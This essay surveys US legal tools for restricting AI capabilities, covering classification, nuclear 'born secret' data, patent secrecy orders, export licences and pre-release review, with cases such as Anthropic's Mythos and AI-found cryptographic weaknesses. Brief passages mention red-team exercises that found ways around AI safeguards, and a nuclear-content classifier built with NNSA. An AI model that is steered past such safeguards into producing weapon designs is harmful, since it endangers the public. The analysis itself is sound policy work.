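# Government classification and restriction of AI capabilities: the legal tools and the evidence of their use

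## What can be classified or restricted, and what counts as evidence

Government restriction of AI capabilities is the use of state authority, or of state influence short of an order, to limit who may hold an AI model, use it, or learn what it can do. States have long restricted other technologies this way, including nuclear weapon design and strong encryption. In 2026 officials in Washington applied several of the same methods to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The practical question is whether a government can keep an AI system's dangerous findings secret, and whether any government has done so.

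A recent case shows how hard it is to decide what counts as evidence of restriction. On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies published a joint statement: the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications; the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which advises the president on cyber policy; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" that bear on the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies added that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Some companies and agencies therefore know something about working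 encryption that the public does not, but readers cannot tell from the statement whether an official ordered the details withheld or the companies chose to withhold them.

### The things a government might restrict

"AI capability" covers several things that differ greatly in how they can be controlled. The most tangible is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Another is model access, which means using the model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface, without receiving the weights. The developer can still monitor what customers ask for and cut them off.

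An output is whatever the model produces for a user, such as text, code or a mathematical proof. A capability finding is knowledge that a model can do a certain thing, or knowledge of a result it has produced, such as a newly found software weakness. The two overlap. For example, a proof is an output when the model writes it and becomes a finding when a person reads and understands it.

Governments also produce their own knowledge by testing models. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a classified benchmark of cyber capability determines which models fall under a new review scheme, according to R&D World (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, relays a press account that the NSA has also spent months using AI to examine cryptographic standards and keeps the results to itself.

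A restriction on one of these objects need not apply to the others. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published two new attacks on cryptographic schemes. Green (2026) notes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that both were outputs of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not released. Anyone could read the results, though almost nobody could use the model that produced them. A model could equally be on open sale while its most alarming results are kept secret.

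A restriction can therefore fail because of an object it does not cover. Banning publication of a proof achieves little if thousands of customers can ask the same model to write it again, and closing the model achieves little once somebody has posted the proof. Researchers who learn only that a finding exists still learn that a search is worth their time. In late November 2026 an Anthropic engineer mentioned online that a group of cryptographers had formed to review some results. The remark helped to feed days of rumour about a major break in encryption, according to iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption*.

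### What a government can do about them

A government classifies information when it formally decides that the information must stay secret for national security, with penalties for unauthorised disclosure. Things that a person can know or write down, such as findings and test results, are easier to classify than a service that a company sells to millions of people.

An order against disclosure is narrower. It bars a particular person from disclosing particular information, which that person may have created without government help. For example, the US government can issue a secrecy order forbidding disclosure of an invention described in a patent application.

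A licence requirement can apply to an item that isn't secret. The holder needs permission before sending the item abroad or giving it to a foreign person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these export rules for most commercial technology. BIS can publish a rule for everyone, or it can write to a single company and tell it that named items now need a licence.

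In a pre-release review, government staff test a model before its developer releases it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is one of the bodies that do this testing. A review restricts a model only by delaying its release, unless officials have the power or leverage to act on what they find. But it also gives the government new knowledge, which officials can then classify.

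A request is formally the weakest act. Officials ask a company to hold something back, and the company is free to refuse, though how free is debatable. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) writes that the review process under the June order ran for its first eight weeks with no legal basis beyond government pressure, and that the laboratories probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. No company has confirmed this reading of their motives. Still, a government that grants export licences and awards contracts can put pressure on a company even when it only makes a request.

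### When the company itself decides

Developers also withhold models and findings by choice, and from outside this can look exactly like state secrecy. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had trained this model and did not plan to make it generally available. Through the programme of the same name, selected organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software.

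Anthropic chose which organisations could use the model. It named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Participants could reach the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so as users they received access to the model but not a copy of its weights.

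The stated reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which Anthropic judged to be greater than that of all but the most skilled humans. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long and wanted to give defenders a head start. It also wanted time to build safeguards that would detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

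The company made some information about the model public, including a 244-page model card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published such a card without offering the model commercially. For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full description. Readers cannot recover the description from the hash, but once the flaw is repaired and Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company had that exact text in April.

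A large amount of knowledge can build up behind such an arrangement. R&D World reported that in the first month or so, roughly 50 partners used Mythos to flag more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws, and that Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to a similar list of approved security partners, and restricted GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, over fears of biological misuse.

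Anthropic presented the Mythos decision as its own and mentioned no government order, though it wrote that it had been in ongoing discussions with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. A useful test is who can lift the restriction. A company can widen its own access list whenever it likes, unless a government order requires it to ask first. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic announced, again in its own name, three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for, covering its most capable models, including a successor called Mythos 5.1.

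### Grading the evidence

The evidence for claims about secret restrictions varies widely in strength, so it helps to sort the claims by where their evidence comes from. A claim is documented if a public text or a party to the act confirms it, reported if a news outlet has published it based on unnamed sources, and inferred if someone has deduced it from circumstances.

The events of December 2026 include examples of all three. AI companies' disclosure of discoveries affecting current encryption is documented, because the agencies put it in writing. A British official confirmed the substance on the record: Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", as quoted in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The NSA's earlier request that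 OpenAI and Anthropic pause such research is reported. The New York Times relied on people familiar with the matter, and *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that neither the agency nor either company has publicly confirmed or denied the request.

One example of an inference is reading a legal ban into a remark by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. In WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, he confirms that his company "were briefed on something" and adds that it cannot give all the details yet. His remark would fit equally well with a confidentiality agreement, or with security researchers' usual practice of keeping a flaw quiet until the fix is ready, as Anthropic did with its hashes in April.

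These grades describe the source of a claim and are a weak guide to whether it is true, since reported claims can be accurate and documented ones can be partial or self-serving. The Financial Times carried the same account of the NSA's request as the New York Times, which makes the account more believable. It is still graded as reported because no party to the request has confirmed it, and the two papers may have spoken to the same people.

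The awkward part is what to make of silence. Each act tends to leave its own traces, and each can hide a good deal.

| Act | Traces it would normally leave | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Published rules on who may classify and how; now and then a prosecution or a lawsuit over records | The information, and often the fact that anyone classified it |
| Order against disclosure | A published count of orders; a court filing if the recipient fights | The recipient and the subject |
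| Licence requirement | A published rule; for a letter to one company, a company statement or a customer cut-off | The letter and the reasons for it |
| Pre-release review | A late or staged release; a company statement; test reports, if officials publish them | The criteria, the scores and the number of models reviewed |
| Request | A company statement or a leak to the press | Everything, if both sides keep quiet |

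Hearing nothing about a restriction is evidence against it only to the extent that the restriction would probably have become public. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of the chance of hearing nothing if the government had acted to the chance of hearing nothing if it had not. If officials ordered a company to withdraw a model already on sale, customers would notice within hours, so hearing nothing is strong evidence that no such order exists. Customers did notice the June 2026 export order against two of Anthropic's models, which De Mooy describes as causing a nineteen-day shutdown that every downstream customer felt. But if officials ordered a dozen researchers to say nothing about an unpublished result, we would expect to hear nothing whether or not the order existed. The ratio is then close to one, and the silence should hardly change anyone's opinion.

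A government can also withhold evidence of its actions from the public. De Mooy writes that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its model assessments. If that is right, a lack of new CAISI reports does not indicate how many models the government has tested since. She proposes publishing yearly unclassified figures on the models reviewed and the length and outcome of each review. This would keep the technical findings secret but let outsiders see how often the government uses the process.

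### A test case: the broken cipher

A hypothetical case illustrates most of the difficulties. A private laboratory in the United States trains a model with its own money, without a government contract or classified information. A researcher asks the model to look for weaknesses in a cipher (a method of scrambling data) that banks, phones and websites use. The model returns a proof that the cipher is weaker than everyone believed, along with code that exploits the weakness. The researcher confirms that the proof is correct and the code works.

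The laboratory now has several of the objects. The proof and the code are outputs. The knowledge that this cipher is weak and the knowledge that this model can discover such weaknesses are both capability findings. The weights and access to them also matter, because anyone who can ask the model the same question may get the same answer. If the laboratory shows the result to the NSA and the agency's mathematicians confirm it, their report is another object, which belongs to the government.

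Officials might try to classify the proof or forbid the researcher to publish it. They might require a licence before the code goes to a colleague abroad, or before a foreign colleague in the same laboratory sees it. They might ask to examine the model before release, or phone the laboratory and ask it to wait. Which of these the law allows could change if the laboratory filed for a patent, if it turned out to have a defence contract, or if the researcher had posted the proof the night before the call.

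Several real events have come close to this case. Anthropic's two results from July 2026 concerned a signature scheme called HAWK and a weakened version of the common cipher AES with fewer scrambling rounds, so neither broke AES as people use it. On 30 November, after sharing drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government, Anthropic published an attack on lattice-based encryption, a family of methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. Researchers who reviewed the work told NPR that the attack was completely impractical because it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

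The undisclosed discoveries behind the 2 December statement come closest to the imagined case, because the agencies said the discoveries affect systems in current use. But the imagined case still goes further than the known facts. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

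## Classification by executive order

Ordinary government secrecy in the United States rests on a presidential order, *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets out the labels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. President Obama signed the order, and it was still in force in August 2026. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, names it as the source of the classification rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). On 17 August ISOO (2026) issued new appeal procedures under the order. The Public Interest Declassification Board worked through 2025 on possible structural changes to how the government manages classified information.

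### The four conditions

Officials can classify new information only if four conditions hold together:

1. The official making the decision has the authority to classify.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had somebody produce it, or controls it.
3. The information falls under at least one of eight subject headings.
4. The official concludes that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

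The president, the vice president and agency heads designated by the president have the authority to classify information. They can delegate it in writing to particular officials, who lose it if they skip their yearly training. The level depends on the harm expected from disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must not classify it. Officials initially classify information for ten years by default and 25 at most, with exceptions for human sources and key weapon design concepts. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition.

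A dangerous AI finding would easily fit the order's subject categories, which include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The damage from disclosing it would often be easy to describe too. Whether the finding can be classified therefore depends almost entirely on whose information it is.

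### Whose information it has to be

The White House order contains the ownership-or-control condition twice. It is one of the four conditions, and it is also part of the definition of "information", which covers only knowledge and documents that the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls.

The laboratory in the test case used its own money and no classified material. Its proof against the cipher therefore isn't "information" in the order's sense, and no official can classify it, even if the NSA thinks publication would be a disaster. That danger would help to show damage, but even overwhelming evidence of damage can't replace the tie to the government that the order also requires.

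The 2009 order doesn't define "control", which leaves room for argument. Its predecessor, which the White House issued in 1995, defined control as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. Under that definition, a laboratory's proof does not come under government control just because the laboratory emails a copy to the NSA. Without the definition, a government lawyer could argue that an agency controls whatever is in its files. That argument would not gain the agency much, because it could restrict access to its own copy and stop its own staff from discussing it, but the laboratory would still have the original.

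The condition exists only in an executive order, so a president could remove it by signing a new one. That would remove a real obstacle, but it wouldn't settle whether the government could punish a private researcher who published anyway. The order's sanctions, such as suspension or loss of access to classified information, apply to government employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. Punishing anyone else would depend on the wording of criminal statutes and on the constitutional protection of speech.

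### The rules on scientific research

Officials may not classify basic scientific research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". This rule would do little to prevent classification of the proof in the test case, because a working attack on a cipher that banks and phones rely on is clearly related to national security, however pure the mathematics behind it.

In 1985, President Reagan set a policy for federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive distinguishes fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies or governments ordinarily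 restrict. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189)*, the products of fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible, and where national security requires control, the government is to use classification. Agencies should decide whether a project needs classifying before they award the money, according to COGR, an association of research universities. The Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy for fundamental research done under its contracts, in a memorandum that AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* reproduces.

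NSDD-189 would protect a university cryptographer who checks the laboratory's proof as part of a federally funded project, but not the laboratory itself, which took no federal money and may well regard the work as proprietary. The laboratory has little need for that protection, because the ownership-or-control condition already keeps its proof out of the classification system.

### How a private finding can come under control

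A contract is the most straightforward way to meet the ownership-or-control condition. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. The contracts funded experiments with agentic models, which break a job into steps and can operate other software. Results that a company produces for the government under such a contract can qualify, but the contract does not turn everything the company discovers into government information. Officials could probably classify the cipher's weakness if the contract team found it while testing a Pentagon system, but could not if another team found it on the company's own budget. Real cases would be less clear, since both teams might use the same model and share staff, and much would depend on the contract's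 wording.

A contractor, licensee or grantee who originates information and believes it needs classifying must protect it and promptly send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. All four conditions still apply. A company therefore can't get a purely private finding classified just by asking, but it could sell or give the finding to the government, which would then own it.

Joint work in a classified setting is subject to derivative classification, a rule that anyone who restates classified information in a new form must carry over its marking. Doing so requires no classification authority. Suppose an NSA mathematician tells the laboratory, in confidence, where the agency suspects the cipher is weak, and the model completes the proof from that hint. Any part of the proof that reveals the hint is then classified as soon as someone writes it down.

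Settings of this kind are now common. The Hindustan Times reports that every American intelligence agency widely uses the laboratories' models, typically on secure servers cut off from the public internet. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a version adjusted not to refuse documents with classified markings. By late 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the nuclear stockpile, had worked with Anthropic to assess whether the company's models could help nuclear weapons spread. In December 2025 the agency asked companies and universities about using AI in classified environments, according to FedScoop's *US nuclear security agency seeks information on AI for national security*.

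An output that restates secret files takes on their classification. If an agency trained its own copy of a commercial model on secret reports, it could plausibly treat the resulting weights as classified too, while the commercial version stayed on sale.

Clearances work differently, because they bind a person. People can see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they need to know the information. The agreement can require them to submit drafts for government review before publication, and the Supreme Court enforced one against a former CIA officer in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Suppose the researcher in the test case had worked at the NSA before joining the laboratory. Her old clearance doesn't make her proof classified, but she might have to submit the paper, and the reviewers could ask whether a step in the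 argument came from her old job. A colleague who had never signed such an agreement could publish the same proof without this review. The White House order encourages people with authorised access to challenge classification they think is wrong, but excludes documents in prepublication review from that procedure.

According to Faisal's summary of a New York Times report, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic each to confine further cryptography research to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Coordination alone would not give the government control of the results. But if the team worked under a government contract or used classified hints from the agency, officials might be able to classify its later findings, even though they could not classify the earlier ones.

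### Classifying the assessment

The government can classify what it writes about a private finding. Suppose the laboratory sends its proof to the NSA before publishing it. The agency's analysts confirm the mathematics and write a report. In it they list the military networks that still use the cipher, estimate how soon a foreign intelligence service could build the attack, and note whether American spies already use the same weakness to read messages. Because the government produced the report, it can classify it, at Top Secret if the expected harm is grave enough. The laboratory can still publish its proof, but doing so would not declassify the report, because declassification is an official decision.

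Anthropic's lattice papers of November 2026, which the government saw in draft, come close to this example. Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului* quotes the company's statement in full. According to the statement, the main result is a theoretical speed-up in solving the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards for encryption and digital signatures, and it appears only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. Officials may have written a secret assessment of what the results mean for government networks, but any such assessment has not restricted access to the papers.

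Matishak and Martin report that in December 2026 the NSA issued public guidance telling operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods, without saying that anyone had broken or weakened them. The guidance might be based on a classified assessment. It could also be routine, since the government does not approve any of those methods for such networks.

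Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals a further connection that itself meets the four conditions. For example, the June 2026 order on frontier models created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Each flaw that a company reports to the clearinghouse might be harmless to mention alone, but a government list showing which flaws together open a path into a military network could be classified.

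The laboratory runs more risk when it receives information from the government than when it supplies it. If the NSA replies that the attack also works against a secret military cipher, that reply is classified, and the laboratory's staff may not repeat it. In an emergency, agency heads can authorise disclosure of classified information to people without clearances, but the information remains classified. A laboratory that wants to stay free to publish has some reason to finish and date its draft before it accepts a briefing, because it may otherwise struggle to show which ideas were its own.

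### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, three days after he signed Executive Order 14409 with its classified benchmark. NSPM-11 replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security. Its main aim is to speed up the government's use of AI for national security. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes it as a push to get advanced AI into military and intelligence work while protecting frontier models from foreign theft.

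A classified annex to the memorandum is due within 90 days, by early September 2026. The NSA and the intelligence chiefs must submit standard methods for testing AI systems "at appropriate classification levels", and officials will review the methods before publishing any. Agencies must also form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. These may include help with vetting staff, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and joint security research that companies could not undertake alone. None of these provisions makes a company's research secret, but companies usually begin classified work through vetted staff and shared research.

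The public text does not classify a company's findings or require a company to hand them over. The secret annex might address the subject, but outsiders cannot check. The memorandum is addressed to senior officials, who must carry it out consistently with existing law. The annex can instruct those officials, but it is hard to see how it could bind a company that had not agreed to anything.

### Whether it has happened

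No public record shows that the US government has classified a finding that a frontier AI lab made on its own. The closest candidates are the undisclosed discoveries behind the December 2026 warnings. In the statements that Matishak and Martin quote, the NSA describes companies working with the government to "responsibly disclose" what they found, and the agencies do not call the discoveries classified.

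An unpublished result also isn't necessarily a classified one. In October 2024 about 40 researchers tested several AI systems in an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and found 139 new ways around the safeguards. The government never published the report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites people familiar with the matter who said officials held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, and it doesn't mention classification.

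The missing record is stronger evidence about privately funded findings than about contract work. To classify a privately funded result, officials would have to disregard the ownership-or-control condition, and the laboratory would have legal grounds to object and a motive to do so publicly. The lack of any public complaint is modest evidence that this has not happened. A company doing contract work would have agreed to secrecy in advance, and an agency asked for the records could refuse to say whether they exist if their existence is itself classified. Officials could therefore have classified several contract findings without leaving any public trace.

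## Secrecy laws that reach private work: nuclear data and patents

A laboratory that pays for its own research can usually keep its findings outside the classification system, because the government neither owns nor controls them. Two laws apply even without government ownership or control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about nuclear weapons and materials, regardless of who produces it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret. Either law can bind a person who has never held a clearance, signed a government contract or seen a classified document.

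### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

The legal name for protected nuclear information is Restricted Data. Under the Act's definition, which the Department of Energy sets out in *Restricted Data*, the term covers all data concerning:

1. designing, making or using atomic weapons;
2. producing special nuclear material, which chiefly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. using that material to generate energy.

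The definition leaves out only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is restricted automatically until officials remove it from the category, whereas ordinary classification begins with an official's decision. Under the statutory text on GovInfo, the government's publishing service, officials must keep reviewing the data to find what they can release "without undue risk to the common defense and security". If the data mainly concerns the military use of weapons, the Defense Department also takes part in the decision, and the president settles any disagreement.

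Lawyers call such information "born secret". Two Princeton researchers, Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, explain that it makes no difference whether the information first appears in a weapons laboratory, a private company or an undergraduate's notes. The approach goes back to the first Atomic Energy Act, in 1946. Congress then kept the strict controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, according to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*. (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long tracked government secrecy.)

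The main offences for sharing Restricted Data depend partly on the person's state of mind, so an outsider who shares it does not automatically commit a crime. Someone who shares it intending to injure the United States or to help a foreign country can go to prison for life. Someone who only had reason to believe that others would use it that way faces up to ten years. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is "about to" break the law. For AI, injunctions may matter more than the prison terms, because a prosecution after a model's release would come too late to recover what was disclosed.

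### A weapon design pieced together from public sources

Suppose a customer asks a commercial model how to build a hydrogen bomb, and the model assembles a sound design from textbooks, declassified reports and physics papers. Its developer never gave it a classified document. Lawyers could disagree about whether the output is Restricted Data and about who disclosed it.

Zhang and Henderson think the output could well be Restricted Data, because the definition depends on the subject of the information and does not mention its source. They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government then classified his work. They also rely on a 1979 ruling by a federal judge that temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, which its author had compiled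 from public material.

A narrower reading relies on the exclusion for declassified data. Under this reading, a model that repeats declassified facts has produced nothing restricted, even if the answer looks alarming. Only what the model adds could qualify, such as a missing step that connects separate published facts. This reading seems more sensible, but it is hard to apply because people without clearances can't tell which step is still secret, and an official who confirms that a design would work reveals a secret.

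This argument assumes that the design is correct. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *AI Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recounts informal tests by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, who asked ChatGPT for bomb designs and got garbled results. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemini came much closer to the real design of Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, but garbled the hydrogen bomb. An unworkable design might still count as data "concerning" weapon design on a very literal reading, though prosecutors would struggle to show that it could injure anyone. The tests used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they are poor evidence of what current models can do.

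The law does not treat a model as a person, so only the developer or the customer could have made the disclosure. Just Security considers the same question in export law, where a foreign user prompts an American model to produce controlled technical data. It argues that the user is the recipient, so the most defensible choice of exporter is the company that built the system and gave the user access. By analogy, the developer communicates the bomb design and the customer receives it. The analogy is imperfect, because the developer may not know that the conversation took place, and a skilled customer may have steered the model through every difficult step. If the customer then posts the design online, that is plainly the customer's own disclosure.

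The developer's state of mind would probably be the weakest part of a criminal case. Zhang and Henderson think prosecutors could overcome this, since the judge in 1979 largely inferred the publisher's "reason to believe" from the danger of the material. They also note that developers have publicly warned about nuclear and other weapons risks from their own models. But the 1979 ruling does not bind other courts, and giving a general warning about future models is very different from knowing that a particular answer will help an enemy. Officials could strengthen the case by writing to the developer before a release to describe the danger. If the developer released the model anyway, it would find it much harder to deny having had "reason to believe".

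Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a developer publishes model weights from which anyone can extract a secret design, the weights themselves might be "born secret" from the moment training encoded the design in them. If the developer keeps the weights private and can reliably block the dangerous answers, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. No court has ruled on this. Under a strict reading of the theory, a company could create secret weights by accident and unknowingly store them for months on ordinary commercial servers. For this reason, Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and testing guidance, especially for smaller developers that have no private channel to officials.

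### A filter built with the nuclear weapons agency

A developer that wants to block nuclear secrets has to recognise information that it isn't allowed to know. Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department. In April 2024 NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it give out dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The agency later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. In a top secret environment, cleared experts can compare a model's answers with the real secrets without showing those secrets to the company.

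In 2025 Anthropic, NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories used this work to build a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations into benign and concerning ones. NNSA drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators for it. Such a list can describe what the program should look for without containing a weapon design.

To test the classifier, the developers generated more than 300 artificial prompts instead of using real conversations, which protected users' privacy, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA then checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly and helped refine it. This method also protected the government's secrets.

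Anthropic reports that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing, which would mean about a dozen mistakes on 300 prompts. That figure is a poor guide to false alarms in daily use, because a test set contains far more dangerous prompts than ordinary traffic does. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every dangerous conversation. FedScoop also notes that the system could flag innocent conversations.

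Anthropic deployed the classifier on Claude traffic and said that early data suggested it performed well on real conversations. It also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. In an October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, which NSPM-11 later replaced, President Biden directed the Energy Department to develop rapid tests of AI models for nuclear risk, including tests that use Restricted Data.

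The classifier is the clearest documented case of American officials helping to restrict a frontier model's outputs on nuclear subjects, which they did by cooperating with Anthropic. Anthropic runs the classifier on its own service and could presumably switch it off without a licence or a court's permission, although the Atomic Energy Act would give the company's lawyers a reason to object. The classifier works only where Anthropic controls access, so a thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without it.

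### Secrecy orders on patent applications

An inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. A published patent on a weapon would therefore give readers instructions for building it. The United States first imposed secrecy orders on patent applications during the First World War and did so again in the Second (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). The 1951 Act made the system permanent.

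The process begins when an inventor files a patent application, even a provisional one. A group at the Patent Office compares it with a classified list of sensitive subjects. The latest version the public can read dates from 1971 and includes chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. If the application matches an entry, the office sends it to an interested agency, such as the Navy or the NSA.

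If the agency's head concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). There are three types of order. The first covers technology already under export control and allows the inventor to file for patents in certain foreign countries. The second covers classified material and lets the inventor share it under the usual rules for handling it. The third is a general ban on disclosure without the commissioner's consent.

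While an order is in force, the office will neither publish the application nor grant the patent. The inventor and others who know of the invention may not disclose it. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent rights, and a deliberate breach can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison. In peacetime the government must renew the order every year, but it can do so any number of times. An application filed in 1936 for a device to encode messages stayed secret until 2000.

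Inventors can ask the government to lift a secrecy order and, if it refuses, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor considers success unlikely, because applicants may never learn why officials chose their invention. Inventors can also claim compensation from the agency that wanted the order. If the two sides can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. But it is hard to prove what an invention would have earned while it must stay secret. A 1980 congressional report called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

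### How many orders there are

FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the Patent Office's figures up to the end of fiscal year 2024 (30 September 2024). The last column counts "John Doe" orders, the officials' term for secrecy orders on private inventors whose work had no government support.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
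| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The 6,471 orders in force had built up over decades. According to FAS (2016), most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government helped to pay for, so in those cases it is largely keeping its own work secret. The Navy and the Air Force together requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), so even in that unusually busy year only about one in 1,700 led to an order.

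The only figures for fiscal 2025 are second-hand. A speaker in *Your patent sucks*, a transcribed discussion of secrecy orders, puts the total in force at 6,543 and the year's "John Doe" orders at 18. These numbers are plausible given the earlier ones, but they do not come from an official table.

### What the patent law misses

The Act works only through patent applications, so the Patent Office can't screen the inventions of a company that never files one. AI developers have good reasons to keep valuable methods as trade secrets. A closed model's weights are valuable partly because competitors can't copy them, and a patent application would require the developer to explain how the invention works.

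Inventors can also get around the Act by publishing first, because they can still apply for an American patent within a year. Nestor argues that a change to patent law that took effect in 2013 widened the exceptions for such early disclosures and so made secrecy orders less effective. The invention may have been online for months by the time an official reads the application. A secrecy order could still delay the patent, but it could not make the invention secret again.

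### The broken cipher under both laws

The Atomic Energy Act would not cover the laboratory's proof that a widely used cipher is weak, however dangerous the result, because a cipher for banks and phones has nothing to do with weapon design, nuclear material or nuclear energy. It might cover a finding about the weapons themselves, such as a way to defeat the lock that prevents unauthorised use of a warhead. That finding would plainly concern the use of atomic weapons and could be Restricted Data even if a private model produced it.

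The Invention Secrecy Act could apply only if the laboratory applied for a patent. Officials have used it on private cryptographic work, including in 1978. But the laboratory would have little reason to file. Patent law excludes pure mathematics, so the proof would not qualify. The laboratory might try to patent a method of running the attack on a computer, but few companies would pay for a licence to break other people's encryption. If it filed anyway, the NSA could ask for a secrecy order, which would require the researcher to cancel her conference talk.

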